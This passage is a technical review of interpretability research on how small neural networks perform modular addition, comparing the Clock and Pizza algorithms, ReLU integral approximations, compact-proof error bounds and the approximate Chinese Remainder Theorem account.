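The team defined two metrics that capture differences between the algorithms and can be computed for any network. One of them, gradient symmetricity, compares the network's sensitivity to its two inputs. For a triple (a, b, c), the program calculates how the logit for c responds to a small change in each entry of a's embedding, and does the same for b. It then takes the cosine similarity of the two resulting vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, and averages it over 100 random triples.

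In the Pizza algorithm, only the sum of the embeddings matters, so a small change to either embedding has the same effect, and the measure equals 1. In the Clock algorithm, the effect of changing one embedding depends on the value of the other. Model A scores 99.37 per cent on this measure and Model B scores 33.36 per cent.

Model B's score of 33 per cent rules out a pure Pizza, but it is higher than a pure Clock would give. Differentiating the Clock formula gives a similarity of cos(w_k(a−b)) on each circle, which averages zero over all pairs. The paper does not make this comparison. The higher score suggests that part of Model B's computation treats the two inputs alike, perhaps in its MLP.

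Distance irrelevance looks only at the logits for correct answers. The program sorts the pairs into 59 groups by their difference a − b, finds the standard deviation of the correct logits within each group, and averages these figures. It then divides by the standard deviation over all pairs:

distance irrelevance = (average standard deviation within a group) / (standard deviation over all pairs).

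The measure is 0 if the difference fully determines the correct logit, since the logit then does not vary within a group, and close to 1 if the difference has no influence. Model A scores 0.17 and Model B 0.85. According to Zhong and colleagues, Pizzas typically score between 0 and 0.4 and Clocks between 0.4 and 1. They treat a low score as decisive evidence for a Pizza, and use symmetric gradients to rule out a Clock.

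This measure is undefined for an exact Clock, because the correct logit is the same for every pair and both standard deviations are zero. A real Clock gets a score only because its correct logits vary slightly, and the score depends on the source of that variation, not its size. A nearly perfect Clock with a tiny leftover dependence on a − b could therefore score like a Pizza. Even with Model B's score of 0.85, a − b could account for up to 28 per cent of the variance in its correct logits.

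The most direct evidence comes from comparing the logits with the two formulas. The team kept only one circle in Model A's embedding, ran every input pair through the network, and measured how much of the variance in the 59 · 59 · 59 logits each formula explains.

| Circle kept in Model A | Clock formula | Pizza formula |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency 17 | 75.41% | 99.18% |
| Frequency 3 | 75.62% | 99.18% |
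| Frequency 44 | 75.38% | 99.28% |

The Pizza formula leaves less than 1 per cent unexplained, while the Clock formula leaves about 25 per cent. The procedure is also stronger than the 2023 ablations that subtract waves from a neuron's activations, because it changes what goes into the network and the change passes through every later layer.

The paper gives no such table for Model B. The evidence that Model B is a Clock comes from the two measures and from plots, one of which does not fully fit. With a single circle left, Model B's correct logits did not depend on a − b, as the Clock formula predicts, but they did vary with a + b, which the formula does not predict. The team guesses that the network computes the angle of a + b almost perfectly but reads it out imperfectly when the other circles are missing. Model A's mechanism is therefore better established than Model B's, though Model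 B is the one that resembles the original transformer.

### Changing the attention rate

To see what decides between the algorithms, Zhong and colleagues built networks that lie between the two models. They replaced each head's attention matrix M with

rate · M + (1 − rate) · J,

where J is a matrix of 1s. An attention rate of 0 gives Model A and a rate of 1 gives Model B. They trained one batch of one-layer transformers with random rates at the default width of 128, and another in which the width also varied, from 32 to 512. Width here means the length of the embedding. The number of neurons is always four times as large, so a wider network also has a bigger MLP.

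At width 128, networks with a low attention rate scored as Pizzas and those with a high rate scored as Clocks. The attention rate separating the two rose almost linearly with width. To draw this boundary, the team counted a network as a Pizza if its gradient symmetricity was above 98 per cent or, in a second version, if its distance irrelevance was below 0.6. The second cut-off is looser than the 0.4 they give elsewhere as the top of the usual Pizza range, so the boundary's exact position means little.

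*The Clock and the Pizza* explains this as a competition between attention and the MLP. A higher attention rate makes attention more useful for multiplying. Widening the network makes the MLP more capable but helps attention less, because each attention weight is still a single number.

If this is right, a wide enough network should become a Pizza even with ordinary attention. The team trained transformers of width 1,024 at a rate of 1 and "after several tries" got one with a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 0.995. They do not say how many tries failed, so the result shows that a network with ordinary attention can become a Pizza, but not how often this happens. In one run with ordinary attention, the logits showed a Pizza-like pattern early in training that gradually faded.

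The paper describes the transition between the two algorithms as both sharp and continuous, and suggests that a network near the boundary could run the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others. It does not measure this, because both measures give one score for a whole network.

The transition does not seem to depend on small choices in the set-up. It also appeared with GeLU, a smoother alternative to ReLU, and when the first and second numbers had separate embeddings. The two sets of embeddings often lined up on the same circles, though not always exactly. In one Pizza network, 6 in the first position matched 3 in the second on one circle, so the logits were highest for pairs with that offset rather than for equal numbers.

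Experiments on networks without attention suggest that attention only partly explains which algorithm a network learns. All of these networks had trainable embeddings, and most added the two embeddings before the first layer of neurons. Among those that did, versions with an extra linear layer were more Pizza-like. One design instead placed the embeddings side by side, so that each neuron had separate weights for a and b. Its distance irrelevance was generally very high, even though it had no attention to perform multiplication. The team found this surprising and left it for later study.

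Gromov's derivation offers an explanation. In it, the terms in a − b cancel when each neuron has independent phases for a and b, and adding the embeddings first makes independent phases much harder to achieve. Giving the two numbers separate embeddings but still adding them made little difference. That fits this account, because changing how the two circles line up shifts all the neurons' waves together. High distance irrelevance therefore doesn't prove that attention multiplies anything.

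The experiments took 226 days of computing on V100 graphics processors, although the team expect a replication to need much less.

### Embeddings that are not circles

The main plots leave out most of the trained networks. Zhong and colleagues classed the embeddings as circular in only 34.31 per cent of the one-layer transformers that reached 100 per cent validation accuracy. For networks with two, three and four layers, the figures were 9.95, 11.55 and 6.08 per cent. The claim that Clocks and Pizzas dominate applies to the networks with circular embeddings.

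When the team plotted the principal components of the other networks' embeddings, the points formed lines or looping three-dimensional curves. The team called these solutions non-circular algorithms and left their analysis to future work. Some networks with such embeddings and a low attention rate still had the symmetric gradients and low distance irrelevance of the Pizza algorithm.

It is doubtful that two-thirds of the one-layer networks use something other than circles. The circularity filter measures how much of each of the embedding's first four principal components a single wave can explain, and requires an average of at least 99.5 per cent. This is a strict test of whether each component contains only one frequency, not of whether the network uses circles.

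If a network has two perfect circles of equal size at different frequencies, principal component analysis cannot distinguish them, because every direction in the four-dimensional space they share has the same variance. It may return components that are equal mixtures of two waves, which would score only 50 per cent. The same kind of mixing turned 575-lab's four clean circles into a shapeless cloud.

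Two later papers support this reading. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (2024) finds that, on the same embedding, a Fourier transform reveals the circles better than principal components, which it calls a loose approximation to them. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* reruns the analysis and traces the looping curves to plots that pair components of different frequencies. The figure of 34.31 per cent is therefore best read as a lower bound on the share of one-layer networks that use circles. Neither paper shows that all the rejected networks have circles, and the low figures for deeper networks are harder to interpret because the extra layers could do something else.

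### Clock, Pizza and the original evidence

Nanda and colleagues did not know about the Pizza algorithm in early 2023, so they had no reason to test for it. Most of their evidence would have been the same if the mainline model had used the Pizza algorithm, because both algorithms need embeddings with a few frequencies and both read out cosines and sines in c.

The fits to single neurons don't distinguish the Clock from the Pizza either. A neuron that applies a ReLU to cos(w_k a) + cos(w_k b) is a natural building block for the Pizza algorithm. The formula that Nanda and colleagues fitted to neurons would explain about 96 per cent of the variance in its activation, which is above their threshold of 85 per cent.

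The ablations are no more decisive. The Pizza's height, |cos(w_k(a−b)/2)|, averages 2/π, or about 0.64, over all pairs with the same sum. Keeping only the waves in a + b therefore turns a Pizza's logits into a Clock's logits at 64 per cent of full height. These logits still pick the right answer for every pair, and do better than the original Pizza logits on nearly opposite inputs. A Pizza network could thus pass the ablation that keeps only the Clock's waves, and might even improve, as the mainline model did.

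The fit to the logits is more informative, because the two formulas predict different amounts of unexplained variance. The following calculation is in neither paper. Take a network whose logits follow the Pizza formula exactly:

|cos(w_k(a−b)/2)| · cos(w_k(a+b−c)).

A Clock fit has to replace the first factor with a constant. The best constant is that factor's average, 2/π, and the average of its square is ½. The second factor is the same in both formulas, so the share of variance that the Clock fit explains is

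(2/π)² / ½ = 8/π² ≈ 0.81.

The product of two waves of different frequencies averages to zero over all candidates c, so the result holds for any number of circles with any weights. Nanda and colleagues reported 95 per cent for the mainline model, which leaves 5 per cent unexplained, compared with 19 per cent for an exact Pizza. If some of the model's circles were exact Pizzas and the others exact Clocks, the Pizzas could account for at most about a quarter of the variance in the logits.

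This 95 per cent is not directly comparable with the 75 per cent that the Clock formula explains in Model A. Nanda and colleagues left the network intact and fitted all five frequencies together, choosing each wave's weight to match the logits as closely as possible. Zhong and colleagues kept one circle at a time, rescaled both the logits and the formula to mean 0 and variance 1, and did not fit any weights. An exact Pizza would score 80 per cent by their method rather than 81, so the fitting makes little difference. Isolating a circle matters more, because it removes any accompanying circle that would have made the height more even.

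However, a Pizza with a strong enough accompanying circle could also reach 95 per cent. Such a circle would have to appear in the embedding at twice a key frequency. The mainline model has one candidate, an unexplained sixth frequency in its embedding, 31. Twice the key frequency 41 is 82, which gives the same waves as 31 when the modulus is 113. The other four key frequencies have no such partner. Nobody appears to have pointed out this match, and it may well be a coincidence, because a randomly chosen extra frequency would match the double of one of the five key frequencies about one time in ten.

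The fits along the output directions test each frequency separately. In an exact Pizza, a single wave in a + b would again explain 81 per cent of the neurons' activity along each output direction. In the mainline model it explains at least 93 per cent in all ten directions, including those for frequencies 14, 41 and 42, where attention does not form the products and a Pizza would be most likely. The lowest figure in the four networks with other seeds is 92.7 per cent.

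The Fourier transform of the logits supports the same conclusion. A Clock fit misses 19 per cent of a Pizza's logits, and nearly all of that lies in the waves cos(w_k(2a−c)) and cos(w_k(2b−c)), which involve only one input number each. With five key frequencies, these waves would add twenty components to the spectrum, each nearly half as large as one of the Clock's twenty. Nanda and colleagues found only twenty components of significant size, all products of a wave in a and a wave in b.

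Their published numbers therefore rule out the exact Pizza formula for the mainline model, though they had not set out to do so. A milder dependence on a − b is still possible, because a fit of 93 per cent would allow the height of a wave to vary with that difference by almost 40 per cent either side of its average. The shape of the logits also doesn't show how a network produced them, since Gromov's network has the Clock's logits but no attention.

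The results for the appendix networks are less clear. One, trained on 80 per cent of the pairs, has a Clock fit of only 63.9 per cent in its logits, but the average along its output directions is 94.1 per cent, so a Pizza factor is unlikely to be the cause of the low logit fit. Two others, trained on 40 and 50 per cent, average 83.3 and 85.2 per cent along their directions, with standard deviations above 26 points, so at least one direction in each fits very badly. Among the two-layer networks, the averages fall as low as 71.9 per cent. The averages alone can't show whether some of the circles in these networks were Pizzas.

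## How ReLU neurons add two angles

Nanda et al. and Zhong et al. determined what the MLP outputs by running every pair of inputs through it. Zhong et al. also showed that two absolute values are enough to roughly double an angle, but their trained networks use dozens of neurons for this. In December 2024, Yip et al. explained how such a group of neurons works together. The neurons' weighted sum approximates an integral whose exact value is the cosine the network needs.

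### The integral

In a Pizza network, attention only averages the points for a and b. Their midpoint is (r cos x, r sin x), where x = w_k(a+b)/2 is half the angle of the sum and r = cos(w_k(a−b)/2). A neuron at frequency k takes a weighted sum of these two coordinates, which equals r · cos(x − φ) up to a scale factor. The phase φ is the direction in which the neuron responds most strongly.

Suppose first that r is 1 and the phases cover the whole circle. If we multiply each neuron's output by cos 2φ and add the results, then with very many neurons the sum becomes the integral of ReLU(cos(x − φ)) · cos 2φ over a full turn of φ.

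To evaluate it, write u for φ − x. The ReLU gives zero unless u is between −90 and 90 degrees, where it gives cos u, so the integral is

∫ cos u · cos(2u + 2x) du, from −π/2 to π/2.

The addition formula splits cos(2u + 2x) into cos 2u cos 2x − sin 2u sin 2x. The sine part contributes nothing, because cos u · sin 2u has opposite values at u and −u. That leaves cos 2x multiplied by

∫ cos u · cos 2u du = ½ ∫ (cos u + cos 3u) du = ½ (2 − 2/3) = 2/3.

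The result is (2/3) cos 2x, or (2/3) cos(w_k(a+b)). ReLU cuts off the negative half of a cosine, and part of the remaining wave oscillates at twice the original frequency. The weights cos 2φ keep this part and cancel the rest.

The output weight for a candidate c has to be cos(w_k c − 2φ), and the same steps then give c a score of (2/3) cos(w_k(a+b−c)). The output phase is twice the input phase, as in Gromov's formula for quadratic neurons when both numbers share their input weights.

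If r is positive, it passes through the ReLU as a scale factor. If r is negative, the pre-activation is |r| · cos(x − φ − 180°), so each neuron behaves as the neuron on the opposite side of the circle would have done. Opposite neurons have the same output weight, because adding 180 degrees to φ adds a full turn to 2φ. The sum over the circle therefore doesn't change, and only the size of r affects it:

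(2/3) · |cos(w_k(a−b)/2)| · cos(w_k(a+b−c)).

This is the Pizza logit.

### A case with eight neurons

In an example with eight neurons whose phases are 45 degrees apart, x is 20 degrees, so the angle of a + b is 40 degrees.

| Phase φ | Output ReLU(cos(20° − φ)) | Weight cos 2φ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.940 | 1 | 0.940 |
| 45° | 0.906 | 0 | 0 |
| 90° | 0.342 | −1 | −0.342 |
| 135° to 270° (four neurons) | 0 | 0, 1, 0, −1 | 0 |
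| 315° | 0.423 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 0.598. Multiplying by the spacing between phases, 2π/8, gives 0.469, while the integral is (2/3) cos 40°, or 0.511. If r were −1 instead of 1, the four neurons that output zero in the table would become active and the other four would output zero, but the total would still be 0.598.

More neurons bring the sum closer to the integral. The last column gives the largest error over all angles x, as a fraction of the integral's peak value, 2/3.

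| Evenly spaced neurons | Result for x = 20° (exact value 0.511) | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.469 | 18% |
| 16 | 0.517 | 4.0% |
| 32 | 0.510 | 1.0% |
| 64 | 0.510 | 0.24% |

Each doubling cuts the largest error to about a quarter. No single neuron in the group represents the sum. An earlier workshop paper, *ReLU MLPs Can Compute Numerical Integration* (Yip, Agrawal and Gross, 2024), presents this as a counterexample to the idea that neurons are merely on-off switches for features.

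### Phases in trained networks

Yip and colleagues trained 151 transformers with different random seeds, all with p = 59 and 512 MLP neurons. Each trained on 80 per cent of the pairs for 10,000 epochs, with a weight decay of 0.01. Attention was fixed at ½ for every token, so the results apply to Pizza networks and not directly to the transformer of Nanda and colleagues.

The network examined most closely uses frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22. For most of its neurons, one frequency explains over 96 per cent of the variance in the pre-activation and over 98 per cent of the variance in the output weights. At frequency 12, the output phases are almost exactly twice the input phases (R² above 0.99).

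The phases at this frequency are about 3.1 degrees apart on average, which implies roughly 116 neurons. The gaps have a standard deviation of 2.8 degrees, which makes them about as irregular as the gaps between phases placed independently at random. Yip and colleagues call the phases roughly uniform, which is fair in the sense that they cover the whole circle, though they are not evenly spaced.

The network still comes within 3 to 5 per cent of the integral at each of its four frequencies. By a rough calculation, 116 neurons with random phases and equal weights would typically miss it by about 30 per cent. Training must therefore have coordinated the phases with the sizes of the weights, for instance by giving larger weights to neurons whose phases have few others nearby on the circle.

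The pattern is common in the other networks but not universal. In 100 of the 151, every neuron has the same main frequency in its input and output weights, excluding neurons whose largest component is a constant. Another 27 have fewer than ten exceptions. Of the 100, 78 have output phases that closely follow the doubling rule at all their key frequencies. Only 54 pass a test of whether the phases are evenly spaced, which requires the average gap to exceed the standard deviation of the gaps. The test is lenient, since random phases would pass it somewhat more than half the time at any one frequency.

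Another group found the same structure in a simpler network. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* describes doubled phases, spread around the circle, in a plain ReLU network with p = 23 and 512 neurons. Its most useful experiment changes the activation function after training. A ReLU is half a straight line plus half an absolute value,

ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2,

and only the absolute value contributes to the integral, because a straight line leaves a wave's frequency unchanged. Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value left accuracy at 100 per cent, while replacing it with a straight line reduced accuracy to 4.1 per cent, about the same as guessing. Squares and fourth powers also worked, but cubes did not. This is an intervention on the step that the integral is supposed to explain, and the results agree with the explanation.

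### Separate phases for the two numbers

In a plain network with separate input weights for a and b, each neuron has two phases, φ and ψ. Its pre-activation is still a single product:

cos(w_k a − φ) + cos(w_k b − ψ) = 2 cos((w_k(a−b) − φ + ψ)/2) · cos(x − (φ+ψ)/2).

The second factor is the one in the integral, with (φ+ψ)/2 as the phase, so the output phase should be φ + ψ. The first factor now depends on the neuron as well as on a − b. If the differences between φ and ψ are spread evenly, its absolute value averages 4/π over the neurons, whatever the value of a − b. The average contribution per neuron is then 4/(3π²), or about 0.135, times cos(w_k(a+b−c)). The same integral therefore produces the Clock's logits without attention.

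Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, gives the same figure of 0.135 for the right answer and tests it on untrained networks with random phases. For p = 97, their accuracy is 37 per cent with 64 neurons, 75 per cent with 128, 98 per cent with 256 and 99.99 per cent with 512. *Interpreting Modular Addition in MLPs*, a LessWrong post, reports similar results for p = 113. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that the probability of a correct answer approaches 1 as such a network grows. Trained networks need fewer neurons. The trained network in the LessWrong post was nearly perfect with 100 neurons, and its output phases were close to the sum of its input phases.

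The waves don't have to be cosines, and their phases seem to matter more than their exact shape. In Swaroop's trained networks, the input weights are close to square waves, which jump between a high and a low value, yet the output phases of the periodic neurons match the sum of the input phases almost perfectly. Untrained networks with square input waves do slightly better, at 98.5 per cent with 256 neurons. In the LessWrong post, accuracy stayed above 80 per cent after fitted cosines replaced the weights of more than 90 per cent of the neurons, so the cosine is only an approximation there too.

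### Bounding the error without listing the inputs

Yip and colleagues also used the integral to bound how far the MLP's output can be from the predicted cosine. They treated each neuron as a rectangle under a curve, with a width set by the neuron's weights and a height equal to the curve's value at the neuron's phase. The curve is |cos(x − φ)| · cos(w_k c − 2φ), and its slope is at most 2 for any a, b and c. Within a rectangle, the curve therefore differs from the rectangle's height by at most twice the distance from the neuron's phase. Adding up these maximum differences, plus an allowance for output phases that are not exactly 2φ, gives a bound that holds for every input.

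| Frequency | Actual error, from all inputs | Bound, from the weights alone |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5% | 70% |
| 18 | 3% | 49% |
| 21 | 5% | 54% |
| 22 | 3% | 48% |

Both columns are percentages of the integral's average size. Always predicting zero would give an error of 100 per cent, so a bound is informative only if it is below that.

Running the MLP on all 3,481 pairs takes on the order of 228 million operations (3,481 · 512 · 128). Computing the bound takes only a few steps per neuron once the phases and weights are known. The difference grows with the modulus, because the number of pairs grows with its square.

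The bound is evidence of understanding because it takes little computation. A calculation that skips most of the inputs has to rely on some structure that makes them predictable. If the phases had been bunched together, or if the output phases had not been double the input phases, the bound would have been too high to be useful.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, developed this test on 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers. Testing all 16.8 million inputs gives an average accuracy of 99.92 per cent. A proof that uses part of the explanation guarantees 95.3 per cent with about four million times less computation. Even shorter proofs guarantee at most 70 per cent. Among proofs of the same type, the bound tended to be tighter for networks that fitted the explanation more closely, so the method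 can measure how good an explanation is as well as whether it passes.

The test can also expose gaps in an explanation. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) applied it to networks that combine rearrangements of five objects in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. They could not get a useful bound on accuracy from the earlier matrix and coset explanations alone. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks, in a third of the time brute force takes. Jason Gross is an author of all three papers, so the method has had little use outside one circle of researchers.

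The guarantee for modular addition is weaker than either of these. It limits the error of one integral at a time but doesn't establish how many sums the network gets right. An error of 48 per cent could easily change the answer, since neighbouring candidates on a circle have nearly equal scores.

For the other seeds, Yip and colleagues calculated bounds only for the 100 networks whose frequencies match, which contain 358 network-frequency pairs. In 295 of these pairs, the actual errors were below about 12 per cent of the integral's average size, and the median bound was 47 per cent. The success rate therefore covers only networks that already fitted the basic pattern.

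### What the integral leaves out

The bounds in the table are 11 to 16 times the actual errors. Some rectangles overlap and others leave gaps, and the errors partly cancel. Yip and colleagues don't know how to calculate this cancellation without a lot of computation, so they bound the worst case. They can therefore explain why the sum is roughly right, but not why it is so accurate. The bound also omits the straight-line half of the ReLU, the MLP's biases and the skip connection, although in most networks the skip connection accounts for less than 3 per cent of the variance in the logits.

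In the main network, the Pizza formula explains 86 per cent of the variance in the logits, while the Clock formula explains 98 per cent, even though attention is constant. When Yip and colleagues kept only the contribution of the absolute value, the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent and the Clock formula 85 per cent. The integral therefore describes the absolute-value half of the ReLU very well, but the straight-line half makes the complete network look more like a Clock.

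The difference comes from the accompanying pizzas that Zhong and colleagues found. Most neurons also carry a weaker wave at twice the main frequency, whose phase is twice the main phase plus half a turn. This wave needs no doubling, so it can pass through the straight-line half of the ReLU and even out the height of the logits. Across the 151 seeds, about 84 per cent of neurons have their second-largest component at twice the main frequency. Zhong and colleagues' finished network hardly relied on these waves, but in Yip and colleagues' networks they are strong enough to reshape the logits. This may be because Zhong and colleagues used 200 times as much weight decay.

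An appendix gives the sum with both waves inside the ReLU. The logit is still cos(w_k(a+b−c)) multiplied by an amplitude that depends only on a − b. As long as that amplitude is positive, at that frequency the second wave changes the correct answer's margin over the others but not which answer has the highest logit.

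## Whether Clock and Pizza are one algorithm

Zhong and colleagues presented the Clock and the Pizza as "qualitatively different algorithms". Two 2025 papers from a mostly Montreal-based group dispute this. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues propose one description that covers Clocks, Pizzas and plain networks. All five authors also worked on the second paper. In it, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues reanalyse the two models that Zhong and colleagues released and conclude that ordinary and constant attention lead to the same algorithm.

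The dispute matters for the universality hypothesis, the idea that networks trained on similar tasks end up with similar internal solutions. If the hypothesis is true, researchers can learn about many networks by studying one carefully. Clock and Pizza had served as a counterexample because they seemed to be different algorithms, learned for the same task from the same data.

### One wave for each number

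Both papers start from the simple neuron, whose pre-activation is

cos(w_k a + φ) + cos(w_k b + ψ).

Gromov's neurons and those of a Pizza network have this form. A simple neuron contains no product of a wave in a and a wave in b. In the Clock account, attention multiplies the waves before they reach the neurons, so the neurons of a transformer with ordinary attention should not be simple. But McCracken and colleagues found that the first-layer neurons of such transformers are approximately simple.

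They trained 500 networks with p = 59 for each combination of three architectures (plain, constant attention and ordinary attention) and four widths, from 512 to about 16,000 neurons. One wave per input fits most pre-activations well, and the fit improves with width. Pre-activations in narrow networks more often include a weaker second frequency.

For a stricter test, the team replaced the neurons of trained networks with the fitted waves and measured accuracy again. The networks had one to four layers and were trained with ten learning rates and weight decays from 10⁻³ down to 10⁻⁸, using ten seeds for each combination. For a large share of the combinations, all ten networks kept perfect accuracy. This is better evidence than a high FVE because the altered networks computed their answers with the fitted waves.

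Sums of single waves were enough in every layer of plain networks, but transformers also needed waves in a + b from the second layer onwards. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, by Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, therefore describes both kinds of transformer as having Pizza-like neurons first and Clock-like terms later.

The simple neuron has exceptions. About a quarter of the plain networks in a large batch contained a few neurons that combine several related frequencies. Deleting such neurons from one network barely changed its accuracy.

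### The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

McCracken and colleagues name their common algorithm after the Chinese remainder theorem. If a modulus is a product of numbers, no two of which share a factor greater than 1, the remainders on division by those numbers identify the answer. For example, 91 is 7 · 13, so 50 + 51 modulo 91 can be found from its remainders on division by 7 and 13. On division by 7, 50 and 51 leave 1 and 2, so the answer leaves 3. On division by 13, they leave 11 and 12, which add up to 23, so the answer leaves 10. The only number from 0 to 90 that leaves both of these remainders is 10.

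A network can use waves to find remainders. With a modulus of 91, for example, the wave at frequency 13 is cos(2π · 13a/91), which equals cos(2πa/7) and depends only on the remainder when a is divided by 7. Numbers with the same remainder form a coset, and a neuron at this frequency responds identically to all of them. Most of this research uses prime moduli, which have no such frequencies.

An approximate coset is a set of numbers that are close together on the circle at a given frequency, rather than numbers that have the same remainder. It contains a number c and the numbers within a few steps of c in either direction, where one step moves to the next point on the circle. With modulus 66 and frequency 11, a neuron's wave has exactly the same height at 0, 6, 12 and all other multiples of 6. With modulus 67 and the same frequency, the step from 0 to 6 changes the angle by only 1/67 of a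 turn. The wave is 1 at 0, 0.996 at 6 and 0.982 at 12, and it stays positive for 16 steps in each direction.

The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem procedure uses a few frequencies. Neurons at each frequency narrow the answer down to a neighbourhood on that frequency's circle, and the output weights select the number that is in every neighbourhood.

The mainline model of Nanda and colleagues illustrates this well, though McCracken and colleagues don't use it. At frequency 14, neighbours on the circle are 8 apart, so when the answer is 37 the wave is also high for 45 and 29. Each wave is positive for about half of the candidates, so with five random frequencies, on average three or four of the 112 wrong answers would have a positive wave on every circle. Checking all 112 at the model's five key frequencies shows that none do.

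McCracken and colleagues prove that simple neurons in the first layer fire only on approximate cosets. The theorem adds little to the evidence from the fits, because any wave is positive on a run of neighbouring points. They acknowledge in an appendix that the theorem holds for every sinusoidal function. The evidence for the recipe therefore has to come from the networks.

The frequencies that networks learn give the theory mixed support. In 5,000 networks trained modulo 66, frequencies that share a factor with 66 were more common than the others. Across 100,000 seeds modulo 91, which is also composite, all frequencies were about equally common, as they were modulo the prime 89. McCracken and colleagues take the first result as a sign that networks tend to learn exact remainders and the second as a sign that networks treat exact and approximate cosets alike, but frequency counts can't test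 the theory if both outcomes support it.

A pattern in the pairs of frequencies is more persuasive. Modulo 91, networks that use frequency 2 are less likely to use 1 or 4. Two numbers that are neighbours at one frequency are only two steps apart at twice that frequency, so the second circle would do little to separate them. The exact theorem has a similar condition, since its factors must have no common divisor. (The accompanying circles that Zhong and colleagues found do have double frequencies, but they even out the height of the logits.)

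### How many frequencies are enough

Plain networks with one-hot inputs use every frequency, which gives the largest possible margin. McCracken and colleagues ask how few would do. In their model, a network picks m frequencies at random and scores each candidate c by the sum of cos(w_k(a + b − c)) over those frequencies. The right answer scores m. Let δ be the lead it needs over every wrong answer, as a share of m, and ρ the required probability of achieving that lead. The condition is

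m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For p = 113, ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the second term in the numerator is zero because ln 1 = 0. The numerator is 2 · 4.727 = 9.455 and the denominator is 3.447 − 1 = 2.447, so m must be greater than 3.86. With four frequencies, the right answer therefore leads by more than 0.4 with probability at least one half.

The number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of p. The network can mistake a wrong answer for the right one only if the two are close on every circle at once. Each extra circle cuts the chance of this by a roughly constant factor, while the number of wrong answers grows only in proportion to p.

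The figure is a rough estimate. The proof replaces the cosine with a parabola, which slightly overstates the lead. It then replaces a gamma function with an approximation that is too low, which has a larger effect and makes the result too cautious. Without the second approximation, three frequencies are enough to satisfy the condition, and four satisfy it with a probability of about 0.89. (This calculation is not in the paper.) McCracken and colleagues call the estimate a heuristic and say it is unclear which values of δ and ρ best describe a real network. With δ = 0.156 and ρ = 0.5, the condition becomes m > ln p, so p = 113 requires at least five frequencies, the number in the mainline model.

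The rate of growth is a firmer prediction. McCracken and colleagues counted frequencies in plain networks with moduli from 3 to 4,999 and in transformers with moduli from 7 to 4,013. The counts closely follow a logarithmic curve in transformers with either kind of attention and in plain networks with trainable embeddings. Prime and composite moduli lie on the same curve. Deeper networks use slightly fewer frequencies but reach a lower loss. They suggest that later layers repeat the first layer's computation and so reduce its errors.

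These results show that Clocks and Pizzas need about the same number of circles for the same reason. They provide little evidence about how either network gets from two points on a circle to their sum, which was the difference Zhong and colleagues described.

### A disc in both models

The second paper looks at that step. Take all the simple neurons at one frequency, and write α for w_k a and β for w_k b. If each neuron has the same phase φ for both numbers, its pre-activation is

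cos(α + φ) + cos(β + φ) = (cos α + cos β) cos φ − (sin α + sin β) sin φ.

Every neuron computes a weighted sum of the same two bracketed numbers, which are twice the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint. These two numbers fill a disc when plotted for all input pairs.

If each neuron's phases for a and b are independent, the pre-activations are weighted sums of cos α, sin α, cos β and sin β. These four numbers determine each angle separately, so their possible values form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Adding the two cosines and adding the two sines flattens the torus into the disc.

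Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues state a theorem with two possible outcomes, the disc and the torus. The theorem assumes that the neurons are simple and that the phases for a and b follow the same distribution, which seems natural because a + b = b + a. The neurons of a textbook Clock would instead trace a circle, with the angle of a + b already computed. The team point out that the theorem's assumptions rule this out, and conclude that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

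The first assumption already excludes a Clock, since a simple neuron contains no products. The theorem therefore can't show that transformers aren't Clocks. That claim depends on how well simple neurons describe transformers. The two outcomes are also extremes, and phases that match only roughly give a shape between them, a torus squashed almost flat.

To see which shape the pre-activations form in trained networks, the team applied principal component analysis to them one frequency at a time. They used the files Zhong and colleagues had released for Model A (constant attention) and Model B (ordinary attention), and trained two networks without attention, one that adds the two embeddings and one that places them side by side. In Model A, Model B and the adding network, two components explain more than 99 per cent of the variance and the points form a disc. In the side-by-side network, four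 components each explain about 25 per cent, as a torus requires.

The disc in Model B was a surprise, but it follows partly from how attention works. A head outputs a weighted average of its values for a and b. A weighted average of two points on a circle lies on the straight line between them, and so inside the disc, whatever the weights are. A disc alone therefore doesn't show that attention gives both numbers equal weight, as the Pizza algorithm requires. The disc still wasn't guaranteed, because Model B's four heads could have spread the points over more dimensions.

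The activations after the ReLU are more informative. For each input pair, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues added up the activations of all neurons at one frequency. In both models, the total is highest when a and b are close together on the circle and falls as they move apart. A textbook Clock would give about the same total for every pair.

This is hard to reconcile with an earlier result for the same model. When Zhong and colleagues left only one circle in Model B's embedding, the correct answer's logit did not depend on a − b. The skip connection may explain the discrepancy, since it could carry products from attention past the neurons to the logits. A direct test would be to fit the Clock and Pizza formulas to Model B's logits one circle at a time, as Zhong and colleagues did for Model A. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues do not report such a fit.

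### Phases across 703 models

Two released models are a small sample, so the team also compared the phases of many new networks with one layer of neurons. For each neuron, they found the input pair with the largest activation. If a neuron has the same phase for both inputs, this pair is on the line a = b. As a second estimate, they used the centre of mass of the neuron's activations.

The main text reports a sample of 703 networks drawn from the four architectures, but two appendices report 703 per architecture, or 2,812 in total. Either sample is large enough for the comparison.

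The peaks lie exactly on the line a = b in the adding network, cluster around it in both kinds of transformer, and spread widely in the side-by-side network. The transformers show some spread even when attention is constant. The skip connection may cause this, because it carries the second number to the neurons by an extra route.

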